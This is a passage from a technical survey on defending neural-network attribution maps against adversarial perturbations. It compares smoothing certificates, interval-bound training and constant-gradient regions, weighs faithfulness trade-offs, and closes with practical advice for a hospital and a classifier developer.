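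At a noise level of 0.2, which still works for SmoothGrad, the corrected theorem could guarantee a cosine similarity of 0.9 for perturbations up to 0.11. This is comparable to the budgets in the rank certificates, so smoothing over a ball could still be useful if r grows with √d. Real networks would do worse than this best case. The rankings from integrated gradients already change a great deal under noise of 0.15, so the directions of the maps probably vary too, which would make their average much shorter than M.

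### What 200,000 attacks could not detect

The attacks revealed none of these problems. A network would break the claimed bound only if its maps pointed one way in one crescent and the opposite way in the other, at full length, as in the counterexample. A trained network is very unlikely to do this, and an attack can choose only the perturbation, not the network.

Wang and Kong also attacked the smoothed maps at the perturbation sizes for which they claimed a similarity of at least 0.80. On MNIST at r = 1.0, they report similarities of 0.85 for standard training, 0.82 for IG-NORM and 0.88 for IGR. All three exceed both the claimed 0.80 and the 0.66 that the corrected formula gives in its place, so the attacks could not distinguish the wrong formula from the right one. The results are also consistent with an unproved claim that the similarity is always at least 0.5.

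Checking the derivative at cos θ = 0 takes a few lines and exposes the error at once, whereas more attacks on the same networks would not have helped much.

Wang and Kong estimated h(x) from 100,000 noisy copies and found that the resulting uncertainty in T was around 0.0001 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet, so sampling was not the weak point either. The problem is that T does not bound what it is supposed to bound.

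### Center smoothing and the limits of a single angle

The 2024 paper compares its theorem with center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein published in 2021 for networks with structured outputs such as images. Center smoothing looks for a small ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and returns the ball's centre instead of the outputs' average. The certificate limits how far this centre can move.

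For the saliency maps of an MNIST network trained with IG-NORM, center smoothing gave upper bounds on 1 − cos of 1.21 at a perturbation size of 0.1 and 2.00 at 0.5. Any bound above 1 allows the maps to be at right angles, so these certificates are uninformative, as Wang and Kong say. But their own MNIST values are just as uninformative after correction, which removes the advantage they claim over center smoothing.

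The comparison also put center smoothing at a disadvantage. The method relies on the triangle inequality, which 1 − cos violates, so Wang and Kong had to loosen the method's bound by a factor of 2. Using the angle itself, or the Euclidean distance between maps scaled to unit length, would have avoided this factor because both satisfy the inequality. Wang and Kong did not test whether the certificates would then have been useful.

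Even a sound bound on the angle would not establish which features matter most. The maps (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but different top features. Anani and colleagues object that a single number for the whole image is too coarse, partly because a few unstable pixels can dominate it. If one unstable pixel has most of the total score, the angle can be large even if no other pixel's score changes.

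## Bounds computed through the network, and training with them

Smoothing certifies an averaged map, and Wang and Kong's linear bound for the ordinary map can fail. A proof for the ordinary gradient map has to account for how every neuron can respond to perturbations within the budget. Researchers have done this for small networks by finding a region where the gradient is constant or by computing a range for each of its entries. Both calculations can also guide training, but neither has produced useful certificates for large networks.

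### Regions in which the gradient is constant

A ReLU network is linear within any region of input space where no neuron switches between on and off, so its gradient is constant there. The distance from an image to the edge of its region therefore certifies that no smaller perturbation can change the gradient. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show how to compute this distance and increase it by training.

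Take a network with one neuron, S(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5). At (1, 1) the neuron's input z is 2, so it is on and the gradient is (3, 4). It switches off at the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, which lies at a distance of

|z| / ‖∇z‖ = 2/5 = 0.4

Every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.4 therefore leaves the gradient at exactly (3, 4). Just beyond the line it is (0, 0).

In a deep network, the certified radius is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all hidden neurons. The formula also works for later layers, because every neuron's input is a linear function of the image until the first neuron switches.

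This certificate is deterministic but much stricter than needed. The certified region ends where the first neuron switches on or off, even if that neuron is one of thousands and hardly affects the gradient. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) reports that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees. Lee and colleagues likewise found a median radius of only 0.0006 for a four-layer network on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one grey level in a single pixel.

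To widen the regions, Lee and colleagues add a penalty for each neuron:

‖∇z‖² + C × max(0, 1 − |z|)

It is high when the neuron's input changes sharply with the image or is close to the switching point. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98%, and to 0.0297 at 97%. Even the larger radius only allows an attacker to change 57 of the 784 pixels by one grey level. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions also contained both 1s and 7s. Within such a region, the gradient for a given label was identical for both digits, so it could not help explain why the network told them apart.

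Computing the penalty requires the gradient of every neuron, and ordinary backpropagation made a training step about 240 times as long. Lee and colleagues instead fix which neurons are on, which makes the network linear, and compute the gradients from forward passes with one pixel switched on at a time. This reduced the factor to 21, and sampling three pixels per step reduced it to 2.3.

Computing the certificates for photographs from Caltech-256, which have 268,203 values each, would have taken a cluster of GPUs, so Lee and colleagues attacked the gradients instead. They used a genetic algorithm because it needs no second derivatives. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/256, the median of the largest gradient changes the attack found was only 6% lower with their training than without it.

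### Following a range of inputs through the network

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, let neurons switch and calculate how far the gradient could then move. They use interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

S = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.9

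At the input (1, 1), the map is (3, 0). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, each input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Forward pass: z₁ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, which gives 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. Its highest value is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. For z₂ the limits are −0.1 and 0.3.
2. Activations: the first neuron is on throughout, so its derivative is 1. The second may be off or on, so its derivative lies between 0 and 1.
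3. Backward pass: the gradient entry for x₁ is 2 × 1 + 1 × [0, 1] = [2, 3], and the entry for x₂ is −1 × 1 + 1 × [0, 1] = [−1, 0].

Every map within the budget must lie in this box. The first entry is at least 2 and the second is at most 1 in absolute value, so the first feature provably remains the highest ranked. The lowest cosine similarity between (3, 0) and any map in the box is 0.89, at (2, −1). One calculation limits the ranking, the angle and each score. The certificate by Lee and colleagues doesn't cover this budget, because the second neuron can switch after a move of only 0.07.

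In a deeper network, the backward pass repeats layer by layer until it reaches the image. The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes and needs no sampling. It can also allow for small changes to the network's weights, which an attacker might alter to disguise what the model uses.

When both the weights and the inputs vary, the method has to multiply intervals by intervals, and its rule for this can produce intervals that are wider than necessary. If two factors both lie between 1 and 3, their product lies between 1 and 9, but the rule gives −1 to 9. Wicker and colleagues say the rule is exact unless one interval is centred on zero and the other is not, which this example contradicts. The certificate remains valid because an interval that is too wide still contains every possible value.

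### Training on the bound

The upper and lower limits are differentiable in the weights, so Wicker and colleagues add the widths of all the gradient ranges to the loss:

L(x, y) + α × (sum of the widths)

In the example, the widths add up to 2. Halving the second neuron's output weight halves this penalty, because the ranges shrink to [2, 2.5] and [−1, −0.5]. Changing the constant in z₂ from −1.9 to −1.7 would reduce the penalty to zero, because the neuron would then be on throughout. But gradient descent on the penalty won't move the constant, because a slight change to it leaves the range of the neuron's derivative at [0, 1].

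A penalty of zero means the gradient is constant throughout the budget, which Lee and colleagues also aim for. In a two-dimensional demonstration, pushing the training to the extreme turned the network into a linear classifier.

Attribution-targeted training instead penalises the change that an attack has found, so the two penalties lie on opposite sides of the largest possible change:

change found by an attack ≤ largest possible change ≤ bound from the intervals

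Suppose an attack finds a change of 0.3 in the attribution, the largest possible change is 0.5, and the computed bound is 4. Training against the attack might lower the change it finds to 0.1 merely by making the search fail, while the largest possible change stays at 0.5. If training lowers the bound to 0.2, the largest possible change can't exceed 0.2.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025), which covers certified training in general, states that minimising an upper bound provably reduces the worst-case loss. The reduction is guaranteed only once the bound falls below the current worst case. Lowering the bound from 4 to 2 in the example guarantees no improvement and may reduce the network's accuracy.

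The bound also holds only for the image it was computed for. Training makes narrow ranges likely on new images, but each new image needs its own calculation.

### Certified results and their cost in accuracy

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, two of financial records and four of 28 × 28 pixel images. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers followed by a hidden layer of 100 neurons.

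| Data | Network | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) and German Credit | two layers of 256 neurons | none |
| MNIST | fully connected or convolutional | about 2% for every 0.01 of training budget |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | convolutional | 3% |
| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | convolutional | 5% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | convolutional | 20% |

The share of certified images rose from 0% to 73% for the network that lost 20% of accuracy. This loss occurred on BloodMNIST according to the paper's text, but on DermaMNIST according to a figure caption.

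On the financial data, the attacker tried to push a sensitive attribute such as gender into the five highest-scoring features. Only the networks trained with the interval penalty had any certified resistance to this attack.

The main image certificates rule out 20 particular maps, each with a 5 × 5 block of high scores near a corner. For the fully connected MNIST networks, Wicker and colleagues certified that no image could produce any of these maps. The certificates do not cover changes outside the corners, so they do not give a lower bound on the similarity of two maps.

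They also tested for untargeted changes, but the limit they chose by eye was lenient. For a map of (1, 0), it allows the first entry to range from −1 to 1, which includes a complete reversal.

Networks for DermaMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and certified at 0.025, which lets every pixel change by about six grey levels. On a grey image, the total change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.7, compared with 0.03 and 0.10 for the ImageNet certificates based on smoothing, but the images and networks were far smaller. An ordinary network resisted attacks well on the PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays but got no certificate, because the ranges computed through it were too wide.

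A separate comparison included attack-based losses, among them a version of IG-NORM for plain gradients with ten search steps. All the methods improved resistance to attacks. The interval penalty gave by far the most certified images, followed by a simple penalty on the size of the gradient at noisy copies of the image. The budgets were smaller here, at 0.0125 for MNIST and 0.02 for the X-rays. The test favours the interval penalty because it minimises the same widths that decide whether an image gets a certificate.

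On the X-rays, certified training for labels narrowed the gradient ranges considerably, but they were still about a hundred times as wide as those from training with the penalty on the gradient ranges. These widths are not scaled by the magnitude of the map, so part of the difference may come from the penalty making the gradients smaller.

The stable maps also seemed more faithful in one respect. Wicker and colleagues mislabelled some of the financial training data so that the model would rely on a sensitive attribute. That attribute accounted for a larger share of the total gradient in the networks trained with the interval penalty than in the other networks.

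### Why depth makes the bounds useless

Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between the quantities it bounds. For example, the function ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, so its gradient is always 1. If t may be positive or negative, interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a gradient between 0 and 2. A gradient of 0 would require both neurons to be off, and a gradient of 2 would require both to be on, but neither case is possible.

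These errors multiply from layer to layer. If a neuron has 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1, its range is ten times as wide as theirs, because the calculation allows all 100 to move in the worst direction together. Any single neuron in the first layer can reach that extreme, but different neurons need different images to do so, and the second layer's range is computed as if one image could cause all the extremes. After five such layers the range is 100,000 times as wide, unless inactive neurons cut it down. Within ranges that wide, nearly every neuron could be either on or off, and the gradient ranges include combinations that no image produces.

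Training can narrow the ranges only by making weights small or keeping neurons away from their switching points. Both make the network more nearly linear, which plausibly explains the lost accuracy. Wicker and colleagues could not extend their method to networks such as VGG-16, because the approximations gave no useful certificate. The method also doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which are standard in larger networks.

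Exact solvers avoid the slack, but their running time can grow exponentially. Methods between the two extremes exist, and two papers from 2025 cover such methods for bounding gradients, though for other purposes than explanations:

- *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds a network's gradient with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. If two neurons both equal x, linear bounds can establish that their difference is zero, which intervals cannot.
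- *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes a method by Shi and colleagues (2022) that combines gradient bounds with branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases. It comes close to the exact answer and works for relatively larger models. In the two-neuron network above, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases would replace the box with the two maps that can occur, (3, 0) and (2, −1). The number of cases can double with every undecided neuron.

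Tighter bounds of this kind should also help certify gradient maps, but these papers don't test that. Plain interval bounds are still used. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the backward intervals of Wicker and colleagues to gradients with respect to the weights, to limit the effect of poisoned training data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes interval bounds as sound but generally loose.

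### Attributions that compare outputs

Some attribution methods remove features, for instance by blacking out part of an image, and record how the output changes, without computing a gradient. RISE, occlusion, LIME and SHAP all work this way. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many masked inputs, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. According to Anani and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved an upper bound on the distance between these methods' attributions before and after a perturbation.

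The simplest such method illustrates why a bound is easier to get here. It gives feature i the score

φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

If a perturbation can change each of the two outputs by at most η, it can change the score by at most 2η. Stable outputs are therefore enough to keep the score stable, whereas a gradient map also needs limited curvature. For the earlier rippled score, x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁), the tiny move that turns the gradient from (11, 1) to (0, 1) changes φ₁ by less than 0.012 when removed features are set to zero. The output must also be stable for the masked images, which may look very different from the training data.

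### A different meaning of stability

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stability" for another property. They turn the attribution map into a mask that keeps the highest-scoring features and blanks out the rest. The explanation is stable if the network's prediction for the masked image stays the same no matter which other features are added back. In one of their examples, the network recognises a goldfish from a quarter of the image, but adding back a single patch changes the prediction to an axolotl.

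Resistance to attribution attacks means that the map changes little when the image does. Stability, as Xue and colleagues define it, requires the prediction to stay the same when the mask changes but the image and the map are fixed.

Neither property implies the other. A method that selects the top left corner of every image resists all attacks, but its explanations are unlikely to be stable. Now suppose a network outputs "dog" whenever it detects a dog in patch A or patch B, and an image has a dog in both. A mask that keeps either patch is stable, since adding features can't remove the dog. But a tiny perturbation could make the method select B instead of A, and the two maps would have no top feature in common. Stability is closer to faithfulness, because it tests whether the selected features are enough for the prediction.

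Checking stability exactly is rarely possible. If an image is divided into 64 patches and 16 are selected, 2⁴⁸ masks (about 280 trillion) contain those 16. Xue and colleagues therefore certify two weaker properties. Incremental stability allows up to r features to be added to the selection, and decremental stability allows up to r unselected features to be removed from the full image.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the classifier with an average over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. Adding one feature matters only when the random mask keeps it, so it can change the average probability of a label by at most λ. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest label probabilities for the masked image, the prediction survives the addition of up to

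r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/4, r is 1.4, so the certificate covers one extra feature. Since p₁ − p₂ is at most 1, a guarantee for ten patches requires λ to be 1/20 or less. On an image of 64 patches, the classifier would then see about three at a time. Gaussian noise is unsuitable here because adding it to a mask turns some zeros into other values, so that removed features show through.

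Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid this drawback by measuring a stability rate, the share of masks with up to r extra features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by random sampling, which works for any classifier and needs no smoothing. A sample of 150 masks is enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

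They also offer a sampled certificate for the stricter property that no allowed mask changes the prediction, but it only bounds the fraction of masks that do. If 22 random masks all preserve the prediction, one can be 90% confident that no more than 10% of all allowed masks would change it. With 48 unselected patches and r = 2, there are 1,177 allowed masks, so up to 117 could still change the prediction. For such a small r, testing every mask would be better because it gives a certain answer.

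Mild smoothing can still help. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing multiplies the distance between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so a bound of 0.80 becomes 0.85 at λ = 0.75. They assume that smoothing does not change the distance between the classifier's score and its decision boundary, which may not be true in practice.

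## What each kind of defence costs, and what happens when they are combined

Training a network for stable attribution maps adds computation only once, during training, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Smoothing the maps doesn't change the network or its accuracy, but it requires computing many maps for every image, and the user sees their average instead of the network's own map.

| Defence | Map it protects | Perturbations | Assurance | Retraining | Extra work in training | Work per image at use | Largest data shown |
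|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only adversarial training | original | similar to the training attack, often ℓ∞ | attack results | yes | a search for every image, up to 40 steps | one map | ImageNet for sparsity (Lunk and colleagues), Restricted ImageNet under attack |
| Attribution-targeted training | original | similar to the training attack | attack results | yes | a search that needs second derivatives | one map | Restricted ImageNet |
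| High learning rate | original | small ℓ2 attacks | attack results | yes | none | one map | ImageNette |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad (Levine and colleagues) | smoothed | all with ℓ2 length up to 0.03 | proof, 95% confidence | no | none | 8,192 maps | ImageNet, 64 images |
| Pixel certificates (Anani and colleagues) | smoothed | all with ℓ2 length up to 0.10 | proof, 99.9% confidence | no | none | 100 maps | ImageNet, 100 images |
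| Uniform smoothing (Wang and Kong) | smoothed | ℓ2 | attack results on small images; the proof has an error | no | none | 15 seconds for an ImageNet image | ImageNet, without attacks |
| Constant-gradient regions (Lee and colleagues) | original gradient | all with ℓ2 length up to about 0.03 | proof without sampling | yes, for a radius of this size | steps 2.3 to 21 times as long | gradients of all hidden neurons | MNIST for certificates |
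| Interval bounds (Wicker and colleagues) | original gradient | all within ℓ∞ 0.025 | proof without sampling | yes | bounds computed in every step | about four forward passes | medical images of 28 × 28 pixels |

Only the defences in the last two rows come with a proof about the ordinary map, and only for very small images. All valid certificates for ImageNet apply to smoothed maps.

Whether adversarial training or certification takes more computation depends on how many maps people will look at. With 50,000 training images, 100 rounds of training and a 40-step search for each image in each round, adversarial training adds 200 million gradient computations. Certificates that use 100 gradient maps per image reach the same total after 2 million images, and those that use 8,192 maps reach it after about 24,000. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues also object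 that adversarial training may lead to an arms race. A valid proof avoids that risk for perturbations within its budget.

The reported 15 seconds for uniform smoothing looks too low. Wang and Kong report using 100,000 noisy copies by default and an RTX 3090 graphics card. One gradient of a ResNet-50 takes about 16 billion operations, and the card performs at most about 36 trillion per second in 32-bit precision, so 100,000 gradients would take at least about 45 seconds. Integrated gradients with 20 points per map would take about 15 minutes. The reported time was probably measured with fewer copies or several cards.

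### Smoothing a network that training has already steadied

Wang and Kong also tested the two kinds of defence together. They attacked smoothed and unsmoothed maps of the same four CIFAR-10 networks, aiming the attack at the smoothed map where there was one. These are the values of Kendall's τ:

| Attribution map | Standard | IG-NORM | TRADES | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
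| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Gradient saliency map | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient saliency map, smoothed | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Smoothing more than doubled τ for integrated gradients on the standard network, but τ was still lower than on every robustly trained network without smoothing. On the robustly trained networks, smoothing left τ unchanged or slightly reduced it. Top-k overlap followed the same pattern, falling by about three percentage points for IG-NORM and TRADES and rising by less than one for IGR.

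There may have been no gain because the noise was so small. The noisy copies came from a ball of radius 0.5, which changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.009, or two grey levels. If training has already made the gradient nearly constant over such distances, the average of the copies' maps is almost the same as the original map.

The fall of about 0.05 is harder to explain. An average over 300 random copies varies slightly each time, which can change the order of features with nearly equal scores even without an attack. Comparing two smoothed maps of the same clean image would show how much of the fall comes from sampling, but the paper doesn't include this control. The attack may also work better on a smoothed map, because its gradient is easier to follow.

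Combining two kinds of training helps in this test, where IGR adds a cosine penalty on the attribution map to the TRADES loss.

Smoothing did help trained networks on tables of personal records. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares plain gradients with SmoothGrad for ten training methods, including R2ET, the method of Chen and colleagues, which trains for stable top-k features. The figures are the overlap of the top eight features under attack, before and after smoothing:

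| Training | Adult (income) | Bank (marketing) | COMPAS (reoffending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% → 94.0% | 83.0% → 90.0% | 84.2% → 92.9% |
| Adversarial | 68.4% → 76.6% | 80.0% → 85.9% | 84.2% → 85.9% |
| R2ET | 92.1% → 99.3% | 80.4% → 88.9% | 92.0% → 99.7% |

Across all ten methods and three datasets, smoothing raised the overlap in 27 of 30 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. Adversarial training was no better than ordinary training on any of the three datasets. For integrated gradients on the Adult data, adversarial training lowered the overlap from 71.8% to 60.0%, and R2ET lowered it to 54.0%, although R2ET had improved the plain gradient.

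These tables have far fewer features than an image, so high overlaps are easier to reach. Still, the results show that smoothing can help a network already trained for robustness. It seems to help when the noise reaches beyond the distance over which training has made the attributions stable, but neither paper varied this systematically.

### Certificates for adversarially trained networks

A more promising combination would use adversarial training to enlarge a certificate. Salman and colleagues did this for labels in 2019 by attacking the smoothed classifier during training, and they got better certificates than training with noise alone had produced.

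The same should be possible for attribution maps. If a pixel certificate uses noise of σ = 0.15 and a pixel is in the top group in 70% of noisy copies, the pixel stays in the top group in most noisy copies for perturbations up to σΦ⁻¹(0.70) = 0.08. If training raised the share to 95%, the radius would be 0.25, before allowing for sampling error.

There is little evidence on whether training raises the certified robustness of attributions. Wang and Kong report higher cosine bounds for IG-NORM and IGR than for standard training, but the error in their theorem invalidates the comparison. Levine et al., Liu et al. and Anani et al. report their rank certificates only for conventionally trained networks. Wicker et al. certified networks trained against attacks, but these networks received far fewer certificates than networks trained on interval bounds.

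Adversarial training may weaken rank certificates, which depend on attributions staying consistent under random noise. Kamath and colleagues found that on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the top-k overlap of gradient maps and integrated gradients under such noise. The noise in a certificate is also much larger than a typical training perturbation. With σ = 0.15, it changes an ImageNet image by an ℓ2 distance of about 58, while an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 reaches at most about 12, so training against small attacks gives no assurance at the larger distance. A natural next step would be to train on noisy copies of the images at the certificate's own σ.

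### A constant map passes every stability test

Suppose an attribution method highlights the centre of every image. No attack can change the map, and a certificate holds for any perturbation budget, but the map contains no information about the network. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues show formally in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation is best if low sensitivity is the only aim. The last-layer gradient maps in Anani and colleagues' experiments were nearly constant, and so came close to this case.

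A defence therefore also has to keep the map faithful to the network. Smoothing can move the map away from what the network computes, while retraining leaves the map an exact gradient but changes the network. At the extreme, retraining makes the network linear, so its map is perfectly stable and faithful, but its predictions may be poor.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". For other models, smoothing makes the explanation more robust but can make it less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

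A model with a stable output can still have an unstable gradient map. With the earlier rippled score x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁), the gradient map changes completely while the output hardly changes. Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy. In the experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

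### Faithful to which change in the input?

The trade-off also depends on how one measures faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's measure, with Gaussian perturbations and Euclidean distance, amounts to gradient matching:

average over x of ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

Here E(x) is the explanation, and lower scores are better. The plain gradient scores a perfect zero by definition, so smoothing can only worsen the score, unless the function is linear, in which case smoothing has no effect.

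A different test measures how well the map predicts the effect of a change in the input. The earlier function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a gradient of 11 at x = 0, but averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 0.01 gives almost exactly 1.

| Change in x | Actual change in f | Prediction from the gradient | Prediction from the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
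| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The plain gradient is accurate for the tiny change but wrong by a factor of more than ten for the larger one, while the smoothed gradient is accurate only for the larger one. Removing a visible feature is a large change, so smoothing can make the map more faithful for readers who want to know what would happen without that feature.

Another version of Yeh and colleagues' paper, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), has a theorem showing that if an attribution map is much more sensitive than the model, it must predict the model's behaviour badly somewhere near the input. Experiments with MeTFA, a method for stabilising maps, are consistent with this. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), MeTFA slightly lowered some scores on the usual faithfulness tests but clearly raised scores on tests that take noise into account.

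Tadesse and colleagues propose setting the trade-off between faithfulness, robustness and other properties explicitly, by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. For example, suppose two neighbouring inputs have gradients of 11 and −9. Each input is given an explanation value, and the two values are chosen to minimise the sum of their squared distances from the corresponding gradients plus λ times the squared difference between them, where λ is the weight on robustness. The difference between the values then shrinks from 20 to 20/(1 + 2λ). The values equal the gradients when λ = 0, are 3 and −1 when λ = 2, and both approach 1 as λ becomes very large.

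### Measured faithfulness after training and smoothing

The deletion test by Bhusal and colleagues, called ROAD, fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours. These are its full results, where higher is better:

| ROAD score | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
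| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training helped in three rows and did no serious damage in the others. The block helped most for gradient maps on ImageNette and slightly hurt integrated gradients on two datasets. Comparisons between columns are uncertain because each column is for a different network.

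Wang and Kong tested smoothing after training only for localisation, which does not establish that an attribution map is faithful to the model. Over 5,000 ImageNet examples, integrated gradients scored 0.402, the uniformly smoothed version 0.409 and a version with Gaussian noise 0.411. The uniform version is a weak test if it used the radius the paper gives for its sample pictures, about 0.35. Spread over 150,528 values, that radius changes each by about a quarter of a grey level, so the smoothed map would be almost identical to the original. The Gaussian result is more informative because noise of σ = 0.2 is substantial and the score did not fall.

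*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined networks trained to rely less on a planted shortcut, a cue that predicts the label only by coincidence. One training method made the networks more robust to changes in the shortcut, and their attribution maps put more weight on the object than on the background, but the maps became less faithful to the network. Robustness to a shortcut differs from robustness to attribution attacks, but the result is still a good reason to measure fidelity separately.

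### A hospital that cannot retrain its classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a vendor's network to classify chest X-rays and shows radiologists a heat map with each result. The vendor does not allow changes to the network, so the hospital can only change how it computes and displays the map.

If the hospital is concerned about ordinary scanner noise, testing with realistic noise on old scans is enough. If it needs a guarantee, the pixel certificates are the best option in the table, because they are valid, work with any attribution method and show the radiologist which pixels to trust. If the vendor gives access to the network's internals, the hospital can use layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs about 100 forward and backward passes per scan. If the hospital can see only the outputs, it can use RISE, but that needs 600,000 passes, which would take ten minutes at 1,000 passes per second.

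At σ = 0.15, the noise changes a typical pixel by 38 grey levels, which could hide a faint nodule, so the hospital should first check that the network still classifies noisy scans correctly. If it has to reduce σ to 0.05, the certified radius falls from 0.10 to 0.034, which covers a change of one grey level in 74 pixels. Someone who can edit the image file can easily exceed that, so the hospital still has to control access to its scans. If the scan on file has already been altered, but within the certified radius, its map is still provably similar to the smoothed map of the unaltered scan, as Levine and colleagues note for their own certificate.

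Before using the maps, the hospital should compare them across patients. If healthy and diseased lungs get nearly the same map, the maps' stability is worthless. The hospital should also check that deleting the certified pixels lowers the network's confidence more than deleting the same number of other pixels. If the maps pass both checks, the hospital should show radiologists the smoothed map instead of the ordinary one, with the uncertified pixels in grey. If most of the scan is grey, it would be better to show no map.

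Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which faithful explanations helped people audit models and robust ones helped them reason about "what if" questions. An auditor checking the same network for forbidden shortcuts should therefore also look at the unsmoothed map, because smoothing can average out a small, local dependence.

### A developer who can

A developer who is still building a classifier, such as one for skin photographs, has more options. I would start by raising the learning rate, since this requires no extra computation, and then train a TRADES network as the baseline. I would try IGR next, which clearly beat TRADES on CIFAR-10.

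The developer should decide in advance how much accuracy the product can lose. For a medical product, steadier attribution maps may not justify more wrong diagnoses. The developer should also train each candidate several times with different initial weights, and test it with an attack aimed at the map the product will display.

To test faithfulness, the developer can plant a known cue in the training data of a trial network, confirm that the predictions depend on it, and check whether the map highlights it. This avoids comparing deletion scores between different networks.

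If customers need a guarantee for the ordinary map, interval training can provide one, but realistically only for small images and networks. For full-size photographs, the developer can certify a smoothed map of the retrained network. The same certificate is also worth computing for the ordinary network, since the retrained one could have fewer certified pixels.
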